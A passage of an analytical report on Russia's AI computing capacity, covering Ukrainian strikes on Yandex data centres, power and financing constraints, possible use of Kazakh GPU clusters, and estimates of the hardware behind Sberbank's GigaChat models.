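The sites hit in October had about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). This figure doesn't measure the AI computing power Russia lost, because most racks in a data centre hold ordinary servers and storage, and part of the Kaluga site kept working. Most services were running again by November, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

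By 10 November, Yandex Cloud customers had regained access to about 97% of the files that the strikes had cut off, but the company said the remaining 3% was permanently lost, The Moscow Times reported.

### Whether the supercomputers survived

In mid-October it looked as though Russia might have lost its three fastest ranked supercomputers. Four specialists told the science news site T-invariant that Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centres had probably done serious damage to the company's computing capacity (republished by Meduza as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development*, 2026).

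Their argument rested on how Yandex cools its servers. Fans draw outside air through filters and blow it over the racks. After a fire, that air can carry soot onto circuit boards in rooms the flames never reached. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and the contacts on a modern board are so close together that a few particles can short them. Other combustion products slowly corrode the metal. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. In the summer of 2026 Yandex had begun to install liquid cooling, which offers more protection in a fire, but the specialists doubted that the company had converted every site.

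On 26 October Yandex said that the attacks had not damaged any of the three supercomputers. It had moved them and was setting them up at new sites. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that the ministry had helped the company find extra premises, according to ServerNews.

Yandex's account of the machines' condition is more credible, because its engineers had seen them and the specialists were reasoning from the design of the buildings. Yandex had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers and investors, but it would have little reason to move 472 servers that no longer worked. A move within weeks is also plausible. A server with eight A100s draws up to about 6.5 kilowatts, so all three machines need only about 3 megawatts plus cooling, a small fraction of the Kaluga site's capacity. Corrosion could still cause failures later, and a modern replacement server would cost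 at least $1 million in Russia. Yandex's statement also doesn't cover any GPUs in the ordinary racks it lost.

The machines were not yet running on 26 October. *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports what Yandex said they would do "once brought back online". Their places on the November Top500 list don't show that they have restarted, because the list carries over earlier test results and gives the same speeds as in June. A new test result, or a large new model that Yandex trained after October, would be much better evidence.

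### Electricity and money

Putin told Sberbank's AI conference on 26 November 2026 that "a shortage of electricity, power grids, and complex component base" was becoming a bottleneck in the technological race, and that overcoming it required massive new investment. "Component base" is the usual Russian term for chips and other electronic parts.

Electricity is scarce where companies most want it. A manager at the IT company Softline told Computer Weekly for *In conflict* that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of free capacity left in 2025, and that finding a site there for a 60-megawatt data centre could take up to three years. He expected the southern part of the Moscow region alone to be 564 megawatts short by 2030. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, said that securing a stable supply for a large new data centre could take up to a year. Developers have started to look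 further from the capital. Servers far from their users respond a little more slowly, but the delay hardly matters for training.

Electricity can't be the main reason Russia has so little computing power for AI today. The 10,000 H100 equivalents in the rough total above would need only about 15 megawatts if they were all H100s, while Russian data centres already used about 2,600 megawatts in April 2024, or 1% of the capacity of the national power system. Electricity would become a serious limit if Russia obtained chips in the quantities that American companies buy. German Gref has said that Sberbank needs a data centre of at least 200 megawatts, and ideally 300 to 400. Two hundred megawatts would be enough for more than 100,000 H100s with their cooling.

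Power stations, grid connections and data-centre buildings also take years to build, so the government would have to start on them long before the chips arrived. Nikita Tsaplin, head of the hosting company RUVDS, said construction rules introduced in March 2025 could lengthen a data-centre project from about five years to seven. Sberbank signed the memorandum for Balakovo in December 2020, and the earlier of the two completion dates is more than six years later.

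High interest rates make such long projects hard to finance. Some Russian data centres take up to ten years to earn back their cost, which means earning about 10% of it a year. In early 2025 the Russian central bank's key rate was 21%, so a project financed entirely with loans at that rate would have earned less than half the interest it owed. The government has considered paying part of data-centre developers' interest. Sberbank can rely more on its own money, but smaller operators have to borrow. Companies that rent out computing power have to recover these costs from their customers.

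Because of the strikes, owners now also have to pay for protection against drones or for spare capacity elsewhere. Yandex changed its user agreement on 11 October to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks, so its cloud customers bear more of that risk.

### Data centres abroad and the cluster in Kazakhstan

After the drone attacks, Putin signed a decree that allows Russian companies to use data centres abroad if the security services permit it. AsiaOne reports that neither Sberbank nor Yandex has publicly said whether it will move any services there. Russian companies treat information about their data centres as confidential, so they might not announce a move.

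Kazakhstan is the obvious candidate. It borders Russia and has not joined the sanctions. Yandex has had servers there since 2024, and VK's cloud business has two sites in the country. At the conference in Moscow, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Kommersant reported that Gref often visits the Kazakh capital and regularly discusses AI with Tokayev. Sberbank did not comment.

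Kazakhstan can also buy Nvidia's chips legally. Its two fastest supercomputers use H200s and rank 110th and 128th on the November list, with a combined speed of 38 petaflops. Russia's five ranked machines total 69 petaflops, but less than 19 without Yandex's three. If those three were still switched off, T-invariant's warning that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan by November was right.

The next Kazakh cluster would be far larger. In October 2026, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the financial group Freedom Holding said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. If each server has the usual eight GPUs, the cluster would have up to 2,400. A B300 does more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so the full cluster would have about four times the capacity of Yandex's three supercomputers combined. The cluster is the first part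 of a planned $2 billion centre. The Kazakh government separately plans to run 100,000 GPUs in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

Russian access to the B300 cluster is so far only a possibility. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried mentions no agreement between Freedom Holding and any Russian company. The decree removes a Russian obstacle, but the American licence rule on rentals still applies. Freedom Holding would also risk a lot by renting to Russian companies, because it trades on Nasdaq. Its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia.

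The Kazakh government has similar reasons for caution. Its first supercomputer started late because it had to wait for an American export licence, and the project in Ekibastuz depends on many more chips from Nvidia. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains. If American officials discovered that a Kazakh data centre was training models for Sberbank, they could hold up later deliveries.

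A Russian company's local subsidiary would be harder to police. President Tokayev called Yandex the biggest employer in Kazakhstan, and a Kazakh branch could rent GPUs for its own taxi or delivery services, then use some of them for work sent from Moscow.

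## Training GigaChat and Yandex's models on limited hardware

Russia's largest language model is GigaChat 4, which Sberbank released on 26 November 2026. It has 708 billion parameters, and its MIT licence lets anyone download, adapt and sell it, according to Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026). Sberbank has published the sizes of the later GigaChat models and a detailed paper on an early one, so it's possible to estimate how much hardware they needed.

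### GigaChat's versions

The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes a 20-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The 2026 versions are far larger.

| Version | Date | Parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Eight-GPU servers needed to run it | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 | 36 | 2 | 8.6% |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 | 28 | 1 | 42.6% |
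| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 | 41 | 2 | 80.9% |

The figures come from Sberbank's model cards, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* and *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, and from Faisal's *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (2026). SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software.

GigaChat 4 mainly improves on longer tasks. It plans a task, carries it out, checks the result and corrects its mistakes, and it can work in the background for several hours, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). It can process about a million tokens at once, and it combines quick answers and slower reasoning in one model, whereas GigaChat 3.5 needed two. Sberbank released a 37-billion-parameter version alongside it, Vedomosti reported in *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026).

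### What mixture of experts saves

All the GigaChat models above use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into separate blocks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. GigaChat 4 has 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one that every token uses.

The arithmetic needed to train a model depends on its active parameters, so GigaChat 4 needs about a seventeenth as much per token as a dense model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could match GigaChat 4's performance with fewer than 708 billion parameters. The GigaChat team reports that its 20-billion-parameter model, which has 3.3 billion active parameters, trains twice as fast as a dense 8-billion-parameter model. The GigaChat model's arithmetic per token is 2.4 times lower,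 so routing and other overheads presumably used up some of the gain.

The mixture-of-experts design doesn't save memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to stay loaded. In FP8, a number format that takes one byte per parameter, GigaChat 4 needs 708 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. Training takes far more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure for the model and its running statistics, GigaChat 4 would fill the memory of 142 H100s before they processed any text.

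It also puts a heavy load on the links between chips. When experts sit on different GPUs, intermediate results have to travel to the chosen experts and back. The GigaChat team ran into communication bottlenecks above 256 GPUs even with the 20-billion-parameter model, which was small enough that its experts didn't have to be split across GPUs. The team gave each GPU more text per step, instead of adding GPUs for the same work, so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit.

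Sberbank also saved computation by building its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its best candidate averaged 4.18 characters of Russian per token, compared with 2.70 for Alibaba's Qwen2. Qwen2's tokenizer would turn the same Russian text into 55% more tokens, each of which takes computation to process. GigaChat 3.5 was small enough to run on one server instead of two, which matters because servers are expensive in Russia.

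### How long a training run takes

GigaChat 3 Ultra, the preview of version 3.1 and the same size, is the largest GigaChat model with a published token count. Its entry in SourceForge's software directory lists 14 trillion training tokens. At six operations per token for each of its 36 billion active parameters, training comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The training time is that total divided by the product of the number of GPUs, the peak speed of each and the share of that peak that engineers achieve, here 40%. With 16-bit numbers, an A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. For comparison, the last column assumes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025.

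| Hardware | GigaChat 3 Ultra | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis (1,592 A100s) | 25 weeks | 80 years |
| All three Yandex supercomputers, if linked (3,776 A100s) | 11 weeks | 34 years |
| 8,000 H100s, about as many as Shreya shipped | 11 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 21 hours | 5 months |

These are illustrations, since Sberbank has not trained GigaChat on Yandex's machines and there is no evidence that it has Shreya's servers. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, experiments and the generation of synthetic text. Generating that text could have taken a lot of computing power, because GigaChat 3's training data included about 5.5 trillion tokens of it.

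The result for GigaChat looks about right, because the same formula comes close to the GPU-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for a very similar model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.3 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.7 million for pretraining, on 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market). So a company with about two thousand such GPUs can train a model of GigaChat's size in two months. Even all the GPUs that Shreya shipped would not be enough for a 2025 frontier training run.

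### Which chips Sberbank used

None of these documents names the GPUs used for training, but GigaChat's reported emissions offer a clue. The GigaChat team put the carbon emissions from training its 20-billion-parameter base model at 251 tonnes. If Russian electricity emits about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, training used around 630 megawatt-hours, enough to run and cool an A100 for some 600,000 hours. The formula gives 440,000 A100-hours at 40% of peak, so the emissions would fit A100s running at about 30% of peak. H100s would have run at below 15%, which is possible but inefficient. Sberbank may well have trained this small model on GPUs it owned before the invasion.

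Sberbank almost certainly didn't train its newer GigaChat models on A100s. It trained GigaChat 3.5 in "native FP8 across all training stages", and the A100 lacks hardware for FP8 arithmetic. Nvidia introduced that hardware with the H100, which went on sale after the export controls began. The GigaChat team listed 32 H100s as the test hardware when it submitted version 3.1 to the Russian benchmark MERA.

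Sberbank therefore has access to at least some restricted GPUs, and probably many more than 32. They could be in Russia or in a rented data centre abroad. Either way, counting only the A100s and V100s in Sberbank's ranked supercomputers would underestimate what it can train.

### How good the models are

GigaChat 4 is about a year behind on SWE-bench Verified, where its score of 80.9% matches what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025. The gap is wider on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, where GigaChat 4 scored 35.4% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74.3%. Sberbank compared its model with several Chinese and European ones, but Faisal points out that it omitted the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

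GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranks 22nd on MERA, a benchmark that tests models in Russian, with a score of 0.712 against a human baseline of 0.852. It scored 0.361 on MERA's separate programming test. A year earlier, in early 2025, the leading foreign models had scored lower on the main test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.682 and DeepSeek V3 at 0.677. MERA is not fully independent of GigaChat, since Alena Fenogenova, first author on the paper that introduced the benchmark, also worked on GigaChat's evaluation.

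MERA also doesn't seem to measure much of what has improved since. GigaChat 3.5 scored 0.673 on it, lower than version 3.1, but solved five times as many SWE-bench problems.

### Building on Chinese models

A cheaper method is to download an open-weight model and continue training it on Russian text. T-Bank, a large private bank, did this with Qwen 2.5 for its 2024 T-lite and T-Pro models, and moved to Qwen 3 for T-Pro 2.0. According to The Russia Program, the bank says that building on an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch.

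By this formula, if the original developer trained a model on 18 trillion tokens and a Russian company adds 1 trillion, the company does about 5% of the total arithmetic. The company can also use a smaller cluster, because the run is short enough to finish on a few hundred GPUs.

Sberbank probably does train its large models from scratch, although the Russia Program also writes that Russian companies cannot do this and that models from Yandex and Sberbank are "reportedly" based on Chinese ones. In *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, the bank describes its third generation as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on its own text. GigaChat 3.5 differs from DeepSeek's models in size and internal structure, and Sberbank has published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that outsiders can inspect. The estimate above also shows that the necessary hardware was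 within reach.

Less information is available about Yandex, whose current models are called Alice AI. The GigaChat team wrote in 2025 that the earlier YandexGPT family lacked transparency about its training and that Yandex had not fully pretrained it on Russian texts. Sberbank competes with Yandex, but its criticism is consistent with The Russia Program's report. Yandex would have had good reason to start from Qwen for some models. Training a model like GigaChat 3 Ultra would occupy Yandex's fastest supercomputer for almost half a year, while further training of a Qwen model would take nine days if it needed a twentieth of the computation.

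A downloaded model can't be switched off the way a rented foreign service can, so T-Bank would keep T-Pro 2.0 even if Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen. But it would have to find another base for the next version or pay for a full training run. T-Bank also inherits Alibaba's choices of data and tokenizer, along with any political restrictions trained into Qwen. The Russia Program notes that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. Further training can change such answers, though it's hard to be sure that it has changed all of them.

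Sberbank depends on China in the weaker sense that it uses methods Chinese companies publish. Sixteen of GigaChat 4's layers use an attention method that DeepSeek developed and published. If Chinese companies published less, Sberbank could keep using that method but would have to develop more new ones itself.

### The "sovereign" model requirement

Russia's official register of domestic software long accepted open-source code from any country, so a product built on a free Chinese model could count as Russian. Separate criteria for AI software came into force in March 2026. A stricter idea is to allow only models developed and trained by Russian companies on Russian datasets. The state oil company Rosneft has called this technically unworkable, according to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026).

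Rosneft's argument is reasonable. The rule would exclude T-Bank's models because Alibaba did most of the training. Any company that wanted its own large model would have to pay for pretraining while GPU prices are rising. Most would probably become customers of Sberbank or the few other companies that can afford pretraining.

Even GigaChat might not meet the data requirement. The web text for its 20-billion-parameter model was 64% English and 26% Russian. If "Russian datasets" means text in Russian, only about 1.2 trillion of the 4.4 trillion tokens would qualify. The team could repeat those tokens or add synthetic text, but the model would lose most of the scientific and technical writing that exists only in English. If the phrase means datasets that a Russian company assembled, GigaChat could qualify, though it would still run on American GPUs.

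### Why Russia is behind

The chip shortage clearly explains why no Russian company has tried to train a frontier model, but it is a weaker explanation for why GigaChat trails models of similar size. In Sberbank's comparison of the base models after pretraining, GigaChat 3.1 averaged 69.6 on general knowledge against 71.5 for DeepSeek V3.2, and scored slightly higher in mathematics and code. The gap between the finished models was much wider, at 46.2 to 61.0. On SWE-bench Verified, GigaChat 3.1 solved 8.6% of the problems and DeepSeek solved 44.8%.

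So most of that gap arose after pretraining, when engineers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. GigaChat 3.5 nearly closed it within months, averaging 60.1. Sberbank attributes the model's gains in following instructions and in side-by-side comparisons with other models to online reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked. This method also uses a lot of GPU time, so the shortage may have delayed it. But a smaller model improved quickly once the team got the method working, which suggests that expertise was at least as important as GPUs.

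Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, attributes Russia's widening technological gap to the war, sanctions and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists. *GigaChat Family* credits 33 people, only three of them with running the pretraining. This small team did good work, but a team that size can't explore many methods at once. Nobody has measured how much better GigaChat would be if more researchers had stayed in Russia.

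Experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4–6 billion rubles (about $50–70 million), Vedomosti reported. Sberbank made a profit of roughly 1.6 trillion rubles in 2024, so money was not the main obstacle. A frontier-scale cluster would be much harder to afford. At the Russian price of $1 million for a server with eight GPUs, 100,000 GPUs would cost $12.5 billion, or about two thirds of Sberbank's 2024 profit. American buyers pay around half as much, so the sanctions have made money a bigger obstacle.

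Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the deeper cause is political. In his view, private companies won't develop and sell new technology where property rights are weak, courts are not independent and a small circle holds power. He cites Iran, where sanctions helped local technology companies grow in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them. He also points to Russian founders who have succeeded abroad. Nebius, which Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

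Nebius doesn't settle the question, because it escaped both Russian institutions and the sanctions when it left Russia. Plata, a digital bank that former Tinkoff employees built in Latin America, is a better example for Kiselev, since a digital bank doesn't need thousands of scarce GPUs. China is the obvious problem for his argument, because power there is also concentrated in a small circle, yet Kiselev himself lists DeepSeek among the systems transforming the world economy. Weak institutions also didn't stop Yandex from building the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in 2021.

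His argument is stronger about the market than about the models. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for Russia, especially its state sector. Its main download page showed only 1,308 downloads of version 3.5 in a month, and US blocking sanctions on Sberbank will deter many foreign users of GigaChat 4. With few customers abroad, even a company that could get 100,000 GPUs would struggle to earn back their cost. Demand for AI hardware in Russia is growing despite the shortage, but most large buyers want to run models rather than train them, and they can download Chinese models for free.
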